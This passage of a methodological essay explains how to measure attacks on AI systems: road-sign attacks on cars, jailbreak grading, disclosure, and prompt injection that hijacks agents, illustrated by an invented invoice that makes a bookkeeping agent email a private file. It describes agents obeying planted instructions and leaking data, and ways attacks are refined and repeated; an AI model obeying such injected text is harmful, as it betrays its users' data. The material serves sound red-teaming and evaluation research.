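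The team put the signs on the roof of an empty parking structure and drove past them at 5 mph. Two cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which gave five pairs of car and sign. Testing each pair with three attacks and two surrogates made 30 combinations, and the team ran each three times.

| Attack | Success on other research models, as first reported | Combinations that worked on commercial cars |
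|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign function, and in each the attack worked in all three runs. The other 28 combinations never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. No attack carried over to speed-limit signs, even on the car that had missed the stop signs.

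Laboratory scores also ranked the attacks in the wrong order. FTE had by far the best reported score, and its inventors had shown it working on a commercial car, but it failed on all four of these cars. RP2 had the worst score, yet it worked every time on one car. A researcher who used the published rates to decide which attack to report first would have chosen FTE.

With only three runs, an attack that worked 60% of the time would still fail all three about one time in sixteen. Luck could therefore explain an individual failure, but not 28 of them. Wang and colleagues said that testing one car took over two hours, and that with 30 runs per sign, the changing daylight would have spoiled the comparison. They also had to rebuild all three attacks, because none of the inventors had released their code. Their version of SIB scored 84.5% in a laboratory check where the original had scored 60.5%,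 so it was not an exact copy, though it does not seem to have been weaker.

They are less convincing on how far the result extends. They estimate that it covers at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, counting every car sold by five brands. But they tested one model from each of four brands, and two models from the same manufacturer may use different systems.

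#### A feature that no research model had

While looking for the cause, the team found that some of the cars kept signs in memory after they were out of view. The team showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign at the right place. The published attacks had all been scored frame by frame on models with no such memory.

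Memory changes what an attacker needs to do. Suppose a car has m separate chances to notice a sign as it approaches, and an attack works on each chance with probability x. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work every time. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, it has to work only once. Wang and colleagues' formulas reduce to

chance of hiding a sign = x^m

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)^m

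If x is 50% and the car has five chances, the attacker hides a real sign 3.1% of the time but creates a false one 96.9% of the time. A frame-by-frame score would give 50% for both.

With this correction, several published attacks looked much weaker, even when the attacker had full access to the model. RP2 had worked in an average of 56.8% of frames, but its estimated chance of hiding the sign altogether was 6.6%. The corresponding figures were 47.5% and 5.2% for FTE, and 87.1% and 45.1% for SIB. The estimates for false signs rose, and SIB's false-sign attack had a 64.2% chance of working on a model it was not designed for. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the cars, so this more worrying prediction rests only on simulation.

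Memory probably doesn't fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car without memory resisted every attack, and the car that missed the stop signs had it. Wang and colleagues say only that memory might be a major factor, which is as much as their results support.

The team drove at 5 mph, which was the safe choice on a rooftop but may have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. Under the formulas, a car that needs one second to register a sign has over 13 chances to do so in 30 metres at that speed, but only about 2.7 at 25 mph. If an attack worked on 90% of chances, it would hide the sign only 24% of the time at 5 mph, but about 75% of the time at 25 mph.

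Before publishing, the team told all four manufacturers what it had found. It agreed not to identify the cars individually, and listed five models, four of which it had tested. Readers learned that a popular car had a weakness without learning which one to target. But owners couldn't tell whether theirs had it, and nobody outside the team could check the result on the same model.

### Jailbreaks that produced useless answers

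Jailbreak researchers had a similar problem with scores. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) noted that most jailbreak papers claim high success rates, often close to 100%, and argued that exaggeration was probably the norm. They found that existing scoring methods rated jailbreaks as considerably more effective than people did.

Their explanation is that a jailbreak that gets past a model's safety training also tends to make the model less capable. The model stops refusing but gives a vague or wrong answer that doesn't help the person who asked. A researcher who counts every non-refusal as a success will count this answer too.

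Souly and colleagues responded with StrongREJECT, a test whose prompts ask for specific harmful information, so a vague reply is easy to recognise. An automated grader measures how useful each reply would be. The grader's scores matched human judgments more closely than those of earlier methods.

Researchers still use the grading instructions, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints. A language model judges whether the reply was a refusal, then rates how convincing and how specific it was, each on a scale from 1 to 5. If it is unsure between two scores, it should choose the higher. This is a clear improvement on counting refusals, but both scales describe how an answer reads. A reply with detailed steps that don't work could still score well, and only someone who knows the subject could tell that the steps don't work.

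An agent's success is easier to check in this respect, because the agent either took the action or didn't. In the invented invoice case, the researcher can look in the attacker's test mailbox after each trial. If the agent announces that it is sending the private file but attaches the wrong one, the attack has failed, even though the hidden sentence plainly influenced the model. The researcher should count only the trials in which the right file arrived, and could report separately how often the agent tried to obey. Souly and colleagues studied harmful requests, so their result doesn't establish that hijacking also makes an agent less competent, but checking the mailbox will catch failed attempts whether or not it does.

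### Private warnings that led to no repair

The road-sign researchers could contact a carmaker, but researchers who found a flaw common to many language models had more trouble getting anyone to act. CERT/CC had earlier faced a similar problem when it struggled to work out whom to notify about a flaw in classifiers trained by gradient descent.

One early attempt at disclosure concerned changes to text encoding that a reader cannot see but that mislead a language-processing model. Boucher and colleagues told several companies that a single such change could affect their commercial products. According to Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, they received little response, and most of the providers did not fix the flaw at the time. The evidence was not in doubt, since the flaw affected products already on sale. The companies may have had nobody assigned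 to handle such reports. In Piao and colleagues' own survey, 36% of 264 AI vendors had no established disclosure policy.

Preamble, a company that sells AI security software, says in *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* that it privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, before that name was in general use. There was no quick fix for GPT-3, the language model concerned, so the flaw was still there months later when other researchers found it independently and their discovery spread on Twitter.

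This is the company's own account, and the company has a commercial interest in having been first. If the dates are right, they give a rare measurement of how long a flaw like this can stay secret. It became public within months, without a leak, because other people discovered it independently. Prompt injection needs no special equipment and little expertise, so the secret was unlikely to last much longer.

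The delay would have been worthwhile if OpenAI had used it to repair the model. Without a repair, the developers building products on GPT-3 probably most needed to know. They could not have fixed the model, but they could have limited what their products did with its output. A confidential report to the model's maker reaches them only if the maker passes it on.

Preamble drew a similar lesson and now advises that where a flaw has no permanent solution, reducing the damage and notifying the public may be all anyone can do. It also recommends sending reports to a central database so that other companies can learn of them. That advice is reasonable for a warning about the general weakness, but it is harder to apply to a specific attack on a specific product, because a notice detailed enough to help a developer may also help an attacker.

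### Which practices carry over to agents

Agent researchers can easily adopt several habits from the road-sign dispute. In their stationary tests, Eykholt and colleagues counted a misreading only if the classifier had read an unaltered sign correctly from the same distance and angle. An agent researcher can make the same comparison by running the identical task without the planted text. If the invented bookkeeping agent sometimes emails private files to suppliers after reading ordinary invoices, the researcher cannot attribute all 14 successes to the hidden sentence, and the vendor has a different fault to repair.

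Claims of safety need the same care as claims of danger. Lu's first tests used attacks that did not account for movement, and somebody who did account for it overturned the general conclusion in about a week. A vendor who says that a filter blocks the invoice attack should therefore let a tester who understands the filter rewrite the hidden sentence, because testing only the original wording shows only that the filter blocks that wording.

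Sharing materials is also worth copying, but it takes more work with agents. Lu's group could run Eykholt's videos through any detector, because the road looks the same in the recording whatever the detector outputs. But an agent's actions change what happens next, so if one agent opens a file and another asks the user a question, a recording of the first soon stops being useful for testing the second. For someone else to check the attack, a researcher has to share a working copy of the test mailbox, files and tools, along with the doctored invoice. The researcher can send all this to a vendor privately, without publishing the attack.

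Each sign attack on a commercial car either worked in all three runs or failed in all three, so the outcome seems to have depended mainly on the car and the pattern. Three failures would reveal much less about an AI agent, because its results vary from run to run.

The argument that occasional errors don't matter fails more seriously. Lu and colleagues reasoned that a car could take a majority vote over many frames, so a few misread ones would do no harm. But once an agent has sent an email, later correct decisions can't undo it. An attacker who can keep sending invoices, like someone trying to create a false sign, needs to succeed only once, so a low success rate per attempt can still give a high chance of success overall. If a product's defences reduced the attack's success rate to 10%, and each attempt were independent, 20 invoices would give the attacker an 88% chance of getting the file.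 In practice the attempts may not be independent, since a filter that catches one copy will probably catch identical ones.

A sign researcher can also confirm an attack without causing the harm it could lead to. On the empty rooftop, the attack succeeded when a dashboard failed to show a stop sign. A successful test on an agent makes it perform the harmful action, which on a live system may affect other people's files and mailboxes or send something to them. The researcher can use a test account and worthless files, but has to plan this before the first trial, and some attacks are too dangerous to try on a live system.

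Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that AI testers still concentrate on faults in individual models and neglect how those models behave inside applications and affect the outside world. The attacks on cars show why this matters. None of the published attacks had allowed for a car remembering a sign after its camera lost sight of it, and an agent product may have an equally unexpected feature, such as a rule that holds outgoing mail for approval. But an unknown product can also be more vulnerable than the replica. RP2 had worked on fewer than one in five attempts against other research models, yet it hid the stop sign from a popular car in all three attempts.

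## Measuring whether the attack works

An attack's success rate depends on how the researcher defines a success and a trial. In the invented invoice case, the researcher reports 14 successes in 20 trials on a replica. Someone else could get a very different figure from the same replica by counting an unsent draft email as a success, giving the agent several chances per trial, or leaving out trials in which the software crashed.

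### Counting only completed harm

The researcher should define success before the first trial, and the definition should require the whole harmful action. In *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a set of security tests for AI agents, each task has its own security conditions, and an attack succeeds if the agent violates them. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) applied a strict definition to two attacks on coding agents. The first attack succeeded only if the agent opened a connection to the attacker and somebody ended up reading the secrets. The second succeeded only if the agent put sabotaged code into the company's internal repository, so writing the code was not enough.

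The experiment had 24 combinations of task, model and wording, with 50 runs of each. Every run began in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the computing environment, so nothing left over from one run could affect the next. A reviewer read all 1,200 transcripts and also noted whether the agent's final answer warned the user about the planted text. A warning doesn't change the success rate, but it lets a user, such as a bookkeeper whose file is missing, respond right away.

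Some outcomes are hard to classify. Suppose the bookkeeping agent asks the user whether to send the file, and the researcher, playing the user, agrees. The result then depends on the researcher's decision as well as the agent's, so the researcher should decide before the trial how to answer such questions, and report that decision.

### Holding the system still

The trials should all test the same system. *Decision Hijacking* (2026), a study of attacks on a model that chooses from a fixed list of actions, required one exact model version, treated any mismatch as a failure, and logged every request and response. In its repeated tests, it also mixed attacked and unattacked calls instead of running one block after the other. This is useful with a hosted model because any change the vendor makes partway through affects both groups.

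Researchers use the unattacked runs as a baseline, either to screen cases or to adjust the attack's success rate. In two of its four experiments, *Decision Hijacking* kept a case only if the model chose a safe action in at least three of five clean calls, and all 510 cases passed. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of software that detects prompt injection, ran its target models on the same documents without the planted text and subtracted the resulting rate from the rate under attack. If the bookkeeping agent sent the private file in 2 of 20 clean runs, the invoice attack would account for about 60 of the 70 percentage points.

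If the agent never sends the file in 20 clean runs, the true rate at which it sends the file without the attack could still be as high as about 16%, by the method explained below. The researcher should therefore run at least as many clean trials as attacked ones.

Some trials end in neither success nor resistance because a server timed out or a tool crashed. *PACE* (2026), which tests a defence for agents, reports these technical failures as a separate rate. If they exceed 5% of the trials behind a result, it moves the result out of the main table and lists the causes. Suppose five more invoice trials had timed out. The success rate would be 70% excluding them and 56% including them, so readers need both counts.

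### Checking the grader

With 20 trials, the researcher can open the test mailbox and read every transcript. Larger studies usually rely on a program to decide which attacks worked, and the choice of program can determine the result.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* ran eight jailbreaks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. One jailbreak translated the requests into languages with little training data. A grader that looked only for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases, or 96.0%. A language model following the StrongREJECT instructions counted four, or 2.7%. The researchers looked at 50 answers and found that in 31 the model had merely translated the request back into English.

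The lower figure looks much closer to the truth for this attack, but the stricter grader was not necessarily right in every case. For a jailbreak based on nested stories, a third grader found no successes, while the StrongREJECT instructions produced 56 out of 150. The study had no independent human labels for individual answers, so each grader's error rate is unknown.

A researcher can make that calculation by having people label a sample of transcripts without seeing the grader's verdict. The sample should include trials the grader passed and trials it failed. This gives two numbers: the share of real successes that the grader recognises (the true positive rate) and the share of real failures that it mistakes for successes (the false positive rate). The grader's average result is then

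measured rate = true positive rate × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose an attack works 2% of the time, and the grader recognises 90% of successes but also counts 10% of failures as successes. The measured rate will average 11.6%, nearly six times the true rate, and about 84% of the apparent successes will be mistakes. For an attack that works 70% of the time, the same grader would report 66% on average, a much smaller error. The human check therefore matters most when success is rare.

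### How many trials are enough

Even with a perfect grader, 20 trials leave a good deal of uncertainty. If the invoice attack really works 60% of the time, 14 successes would not be surprising. A confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small numbers of trials:

[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

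Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 56% to 81% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
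| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |

The researcher's 14 successes in 20 trials don't rule out a true rate below 50%, but 35 in 50 would. Going from 20 trials to 50 narrows the interval by about a third, and the next 50 trials narrow it by less. The researcher should choose the number of trials in advance, because someone who keeps going until the rate looks impressive will tend to stop when luck has pushed it up.

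*Learning to Inject* (2026) gives confidence intervals for the success rates of attacks on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks. Two well-known attack wordings never worked in 144 tests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The interval for their success rate runs from 0% to 2.6%, so it would be fair to report that the attacks failed every time, but not that the model is immune.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and agent trials often aren't. Twenty runs of one doctored invoice show how reliably that invoice works on that replica, but they are weak evidence about an invoice with a different layout. If the researcher runs five invoices four times each, the four results for one invoice will probably resemble each other, and the ordinary interval will be too narrow. *PACE* deals with this by resampling attacks in groups that share a task. A simpler remedy is to test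 more invoices, with fewer repeats of each, and report the result for each invoice.

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran most of its 155 cases once and 60 of them three times. Across the repeated runs, the total number of successes barely changed, and in 27 of 30 categories the number varied by at most one. This supports the overall rate but gives much weaker support to the category results, because the 60 repeated cases average only two per category, so a change of one is half the category.

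### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, announced in March 2026, accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent into taking a harmful action or leaking sensitive information, if the behaviour is "reproducible at least 50% of the time" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement does not specify a number of trials.

That omission matters for attacks with success rates near the acceptance threshold. Suppose a vendor tries each reported attack ten times and accepts the report if at least five attempts work. The vendor would accept an attack with a true success rate of 40% about 37% of the time, and reject one with a true rate of 60% about 17% of the time. With 50 trials and a threshold of 25 successes, these error rates fall to about 10% and 6%.

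The announcement also doesn't specify whether the 50% applies to the observed rate or the true one. The invoice result would pass on the observed rate, since 14 of 20 is 70%, but it is doubtful on the true rate because the interval starts at 48%. In any case, the rule concerns OpenAI's own products, and a rate from a replica can't show what one of those products would do.

The 50% rule is a defensible way to sort reports. Engineers need to see a fault to repair it, and an attack that works half the time will show up at least once in five tries about 97% of the time. The rule is a poor guide to danger, though, and OpenAI doesn't offer it as one. The programme may still consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and somebody can take a definite step to fix them.

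### Why a low rate can still matter

Because an attacker can keep sending invoices, even a very low success rate can be dangerous. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have about an 87% chance of producing at least one success. A 2% success rate is far below OpenAI's threshold, yet a company that processes hundreds of invoices a month could easily receive 100 doctored ones.

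This argument's weak point is its assumption that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Suppose an attack has an average success rate of 2% because it always works on one company in fifty and never on the others. Sending 100 invoices to one company chosen at random then has only a 2% chance of success, the same as sending one. Sending one invoice to each of 100 companies produces about two thefts on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

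The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found something between these extremes. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that five malicious tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt each, and 80% with 25 attempts. If every task had an independent 57% chance on each attempt, 25 attempts would have raised the average to almost exactly 100%. Some tasks must have been much harder than others, and repeated attempts did little to raise their success rate.

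CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately. Its five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to an unknown person to copying the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Averaging the results gives these tasks equal weight, even though a data theft that rarely works may deserve more attention than a harmless email that the agent nearly always sends.

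Attackers can also work in large numbers. CAISI helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At that scale, an attack that works once in a thousand tries would succeed about 250 times.

A defender needs the agent to resist every time. *DUMA-Bench* includes a measure, borrowed from an earlier test suite, that estimates the chance of k successes in a row from n trials with c successes. It divides the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n trials. In the invoice case, the agent resisted in 6 of 20 trials, so c is 6 and n is 20. The chance that it resists three invoices in a row is 20 ÷ 1,140, or about 2%.

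### The best of many wordings

A researcher can fairly measure repeated attempts if the report mentions them, but trying many wordings of the hidden sentence and publishing only the best result is misleading.

Suppose a researcher writes ten versions of an attack, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each version 20 times. The chance that a particular version succeeds 14 or more times is about 6%, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 45%. A paper that reported only that version would report a success rate of at least 70%, and even a correctly calculated Wilson interval would not correct for the selection.

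The inflation is greater if the researcher gives the agent all ten versions and counts one success whenever any of them works. If each wording independently succeeds 10% of the time, the measured success rate would be about 65%. This may realistically describe a patient attacker, but it doesn't measure the success rate of one invoice.

Choosing the wording on one set of trials and measuring it on another avoids selection bias. CAISI and a team from the UK AI Security Institute did this by developing new attacks on a random part of AgentDojo's office tasks, then measuring them on tasks they had held back. In the invoice case, the researcher could use any number of early trials to improve the hidden sentence, as long as they ran the 20 counted trials afterwards and mentioned the early ones in the paper.

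A high count of successful attacks can also be misleading. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a comparison of two automated attack tools. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks on a small model, and RL-Hammer found 4,282. Researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and attacked both versions in new ways. At worst, attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the version trained on PISmith's collection, compared with 11 of 40 for the version trained on RL-Hammer's.

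The researchers attribute this to the tools repeatedly rewording a few tricks. The test was small, and the 40 tasks were known weak spots, but the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. A claim of thousands of successful injections therefore also needs a count of the distinct techniques.

### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, January 2026) argues that the published success rates people compare often can't show which attack is worse or which product is safer. The paper treats a measured rate as an estimate of the chance that an attack of a certain kind, used under certain conditions, achieves a goal from a certain range. Two rates are comparable if they meet two requirements.

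The first condition is conceptual coherence, meaning the underlying quantities must be worth comparing. A doctor would not call a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. The second is measurement validity, meaning each rate must measure the quantity it is supposed to. Larger samples do not help meet either condition, and a confidence interval will not show that one is unmet.

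Their main example of incoherence comes from a study by Huang and colleagues, who introduced a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for an established method called GCG, which adds a computer-generated string of characters to the request. But for Generation Exploitation they sampled 392 answers per request, eight from each of 49 settings, and picked the most promising, while for GCG they sampled only one. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

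Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, taking 49 answers at each randomness setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed around 20% at all but the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose as randomness increased. More randomness gave more requests a small chance of success, which greatly helped an attacker with 49 tries but hardly changed the average for a single try.

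Chouldechova and colleagues then questioned whether elaborate jailbreaks beat plain repetition. Junjie Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 tries, with a baseline in which the model saw the unaltered request once. When Chouldechova's group gave Llama 2 each unaltered request 50 times, with its output set to be very random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in Chu's study had scored 88%. This shows that one try was much too weak a baseline, but not that the methods are equal, because the two figures come from different graders.

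*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found that changing the number of answers each method was allowed could reverse their ranking. On one model, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request led the nested-story method by 32 percentage points when the rewriting method was allowed up to 25 answers and the nested-story method only one. When both were allowed five, the rewriting method trailed by 50 points. The researchers had also reduced the number of separate searches, so the change in allowance may not explain the whole reversal.

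A test can also be invalid because its requests don't break the rules they are meant to break. The 160 "harmful" requests in Junjie Chu's study were supposed to violate AI companies' usage rules, but one asked how adult content creators manage their online presence, which an ordinary business adviser could answer. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high success rate on those requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

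The grader's errors can also make one system look safer than another. Suppose two models are equally vulnerable, with a true attack success rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model, it recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, it recognises 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the grader makes different mistakes on it. Similar errors may explain why two graders ranked models in opposite orders in results published by Andriushchenko and colleagues. A rule-based grader scored their jailbreak at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT grader gave 64% and 36%.

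The paper recommends defining what the attack success rate measures, making sure that the quantities being compared match, checking that the test requests represent the harm, and reporting the grader's accuracy separately for each system and attack. It makes an exception for work that only aims to show that an attack is possible, which needs one well-documented success rather than a rate. This exception suits much early work on agents, but problems arise when readers compare such a success with a percentage from another study.

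For the invoice attack, comparisons between replicas are the most likely to mislead. If another researcher reports a 90% success rate against a different bookkeeping agent, allowing up to ten invoices per trial, that doesn't show that agent is more vulnerable than the one that failed in 14 of 20 single-invoice trials. The agent that failed 14 times would fail almost every time if each trial included ten independent invoices.

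### What simulated tests leave out

Many researchers start with a ready-made simulation instead of a replica. AgentDojo, built at ETH Zurich, gives an agent mock tools for office work, travel, chat and banking, and hides instructions in the data those tools return. Many researchers can run the same attacks on it cheaply, though CAISI's staff fixed various bugs in its scenarios before using it.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) identifies three broader weaknesses in AgentDojo and similar tests. First, an agent can fully plan most of the tasks before it reads anything, and only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require it to change its plan as it learns more. Second, the outside data contains few helpful instructions, so a defence can score well by ignoring every instruction it finds. Third, the tasks are short, averaging about 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications. The paper also objects to where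 AgentDojo puts some of its attacks, such as hidden text in the main body of an innocent owner's website, which an outside attacker normally couldn't edit.

AgentDyn, an alternative to AgentDojo, has 60 longer tasks, each of which requires replanning and contains at least one helpful instruction. Attackers can write only in plausible places, such as an advertising banner. A version of Llama that Meta had trained to resist injection was hijacked in 1.9% of AgentDojo cases and 9.0% of AgentDyn cases. Another defence, CaMeL, had stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while still letting the agent do useful work. On AgentDyn it stopped every attack, but the agent completed none of the tasks. An attack success rate of zero would look excellent on its own, so evaluators should always report how much ordinary work the agent still finished.

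AgentDyn also has limits, most of which Li and colleagues acknowledge. It covers few scenarios, and its attacks are weak against the newest models. The researchers also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents kept stopping to ask. That was reasonable for measuring how much work the agents could finish, but a product that requires confirmation before sending money might block attacks that succeeded in the test.

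Some threats hardly appear in simulations. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, for instance through text an agent stores in memory and acts on weeks later. One person classified all the papers, so the exact counts are uncertain. If the bookkeeping agent remembers suppliers from month to month, 20 trials that each start with an empty memory can't show how a series of invoices would affect it.

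Most benchmarks also use a fixed list of attacks, whereas a real attacker can study the target and adapt. In CAISI's tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The new attacks, written for that model, succeeded 81% of the time on the held-back tasks and also worked well in AgentDojo's other three settings. Help Net Security reports a similar gap for agents trained with PIPETTE, a defence by the researchers who compared the two attack tools. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, while attackers who rewrote their attacks over around 250 tries broke up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The second test was also harder for the agents in other ways, so adaptation accounts for only some of the gap.

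A fixed benchmark can overestimate the risk by giving the attacker access that no outsider would have, or underestimate it by using attacks so familiar that the model has learned to resist them.

### When the model changes

The upgraded Sonnet was much better at resisting older attacks than the earlier model of the same name. After the upgrade, a measurement of one of those attacks from a month earlier would still have been accurate, but for a model that most customers no longer used. Li and colleagues concentrated on slightly older models because they thought newer ones had probably been trained on the standard attack wordings. In *Learning to Inject*, one of those wordings hijacked Gemini 2.5 Flash in 23.6% of cases and GPT-5 nano in 1.2%, with intervals that don't come close to overlapping.

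The researcher should therefore repeat a few trials shortly before publishing. If the invoice attack still worked 70% of the time, all five trials in a check would fail only about once in 400 checks, so even a short check can reveal a large change. It can't show that the weakness is gone, because a new wording of the invoice might succeed where the original fails. CAISI's 81% came from the same upgraded model that resisted the old attacks. If the attack fails in the repeat trials, the paper can still report the original result with its date and add that the attack no longer worked on the later version.

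### A trial run at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a public bug bounty that tested what happens when a vendor asks hackers for evidence of this kind. It took place in August 2024 at the DEF CON hacking conference and covered OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers wrote deliberately ambitious claims about the model in its documentation and challenged people to disprove them. Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

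The judges wanted evidence that the model failed systematically, but they set no minimum number of prompts or failure rate. Their instructions were to check whether a flaw was important, supported by evidence, and contrary to the documentation. Many participants were used to ordinary security bugs, where one working example is enough, and sent in a single prompt that produced a harmful answer. A single failure might point to a wider problem, or it might occur only once in a thousand answers. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage.

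To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for the smaller prize, and they submitted a large number. By the end of the first day, the judges had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks and required evidence of a more general failure. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges first rejected single prompts as insufficient evidence, and again when they stopped paying for single-prompt jailbreaks. After several conversations with them, he built broader tests and left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend keeping a small reward for single examples, with limits.

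The target system paired OLMo with a second model, WildGuard, which was supposed to filter harmful requests. While processing the reports, the judges discovered that when WildGuard detected a problem, the system asked OLMo to answer again with an instruction to refuse, instead of issuing a guaranteed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants could not see the setting. Many reports therefore reflected how the organisers had connected the two models. A researcher's replica can contain the same kind of mistake, so researchers have good reason to publish its settings along with the success rate.

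Agent researchers should copy the software's practice of recording every prompt and answer, which kept participants from submitting only the model's failures. Spot checks still found reports whose arguments did not match their own data. The automatic graders had caused more confusion than benefit, and participants had no way to label answers by hand. McGregor and colleagues call adding one the most powerful improvement they could make.

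### The minimum a preliminary paper should state

A researcher with an unconfirmed attack rarely has time for a full benchmark, but can report a small experiment completely. The table shows such a report for the invented invoice case, with more details invented to complete it.

| What to state | The invoice example |
|---|---|
| Level of confirmation | Replica only; nobody has tried the attack on a product |
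| Success | The correct private file reaches the attacker's test mailbox without the user's approval |
| System and dates | Exact model version, settings, standing instructions, tools and defences; all trials on 4 and 5 May |
| Trials and result | 20 trials, a number chosen in advance; 14 successes (70%, 95% interval 48% to 85%) |
| Baseline | The same invoice without the hidden sentence; 0 of 20 (interval 0% to 16%) |
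| Grading | Mailbox check for every trial; two people also read all the transcripts and agreed |
| Technical failures | One timeout, rerun and not included in the 20 |
| Selection | Six wordings in 30 earlier trials; the final wording fixed before the counted trials |
| Attempts | One invoice per trial |
| Not tested | Other invoice layouts, other models, vendor filters, approval prompts and memory between sessions |

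A paper that claims only that the attack is possible can leave out the interval, but it should still give the number of attempts, since one success in one trial is a different finding from one success in 500. The researcher should also keep the full logs, because a percentage alone isn't enough to recalculate the rate under another definition of success. The logs needn't appear in the paper, especially if they contain the working text of the attack.

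## Testing on a live system without harming others

When an attack has worked only on a replica, a vendor or reviewer will often ask the researcher to confirm it on the real product. That is a fair request for a program anyone can install, because the researcher can attack their own copy. But a hosted agent runs on the vendor's machines and connects to other people's systems. Testing it can break the vendor's terms of service or the law, expose a stranger's files, or make the agent take actions that affect someone who never agreed to take part.

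In the invented invoice case, the quickest way to confirm the attack would be to email the doctored invoice to a company that uses a bookkeeping agent and wait for a private file to arrive, but the researcher would be stealing that file if the test succeeded.

Researchers can have their accounts suspended even for tests that affect nobody else. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of popular AI systems prohibited many of the methods researchers had used to find flaws. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Informal discussions with colleagues also suggested that researchers who are unsure whether they will face reprisals choose milder tests, such as testing text instead of tool use. They acknowledge that the sample was skewed,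 but any such effect would be a particular problem for research on agents, because agents rely on tools.

### From the replica to the vendor

Researchers can test most safely by starting with systems they control completely and moving to the live product only to answer questions the earlier tests left open.

The researcher first tests the attack on a replica of the system. Every part of the replica can be fake, including the mail server and the files, so the researcher can run a hundred trials without risk to anyone. These trials can measure how often the whole attack works on the replica, but not how well it would work against the vendor's hidden defences.

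The next step is to run the vendor's own code, if the vendor has published any. Some commercial agents grew out of open-source projects, and running that code replaces some of the researcher's guesses about how the tools connect and when the agent requests approval. Running it can also confirm a weak path, as The Hacker News did with AWS's agent kit. But the hosted product may run a different version, and the vendor may have added checks that the public code lacks.

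The researcher should try a live product only after this, using their own account and dummy data. They should own everything involved in the attack: the supplier's address, the bookkeeping mailbox, the mailbox that receives the stolen file, and the file itself. The file should be worthless and carry a unique marker. A successful test confirms that the attack works against the real defences, but only with that account's settings. The test can still affect others if the product shares what it learns about suppliers between customers. If the documentation doesn't rule that out, the researcher should leave the test to the vendor.

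Researchers should run few live trials. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, under Anthropic's disclosure policy researchers may take only actions "minimally required to reasonably prove" a flaw and should avoid harmful ones such as exfiltrating data. Twenty runs to measure a success rate could exceed that limit. It is also worth asking the vendor beforehand whether moving one's own dummy file counts as exfiltration.

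If an attack succeeded on a product 70% of the time, as it did on the replica, three trials would produce at least one success about 97% of the time. Three failures would be much less informative, because the 95% interval for the true rate would still run from 0% to 56%.

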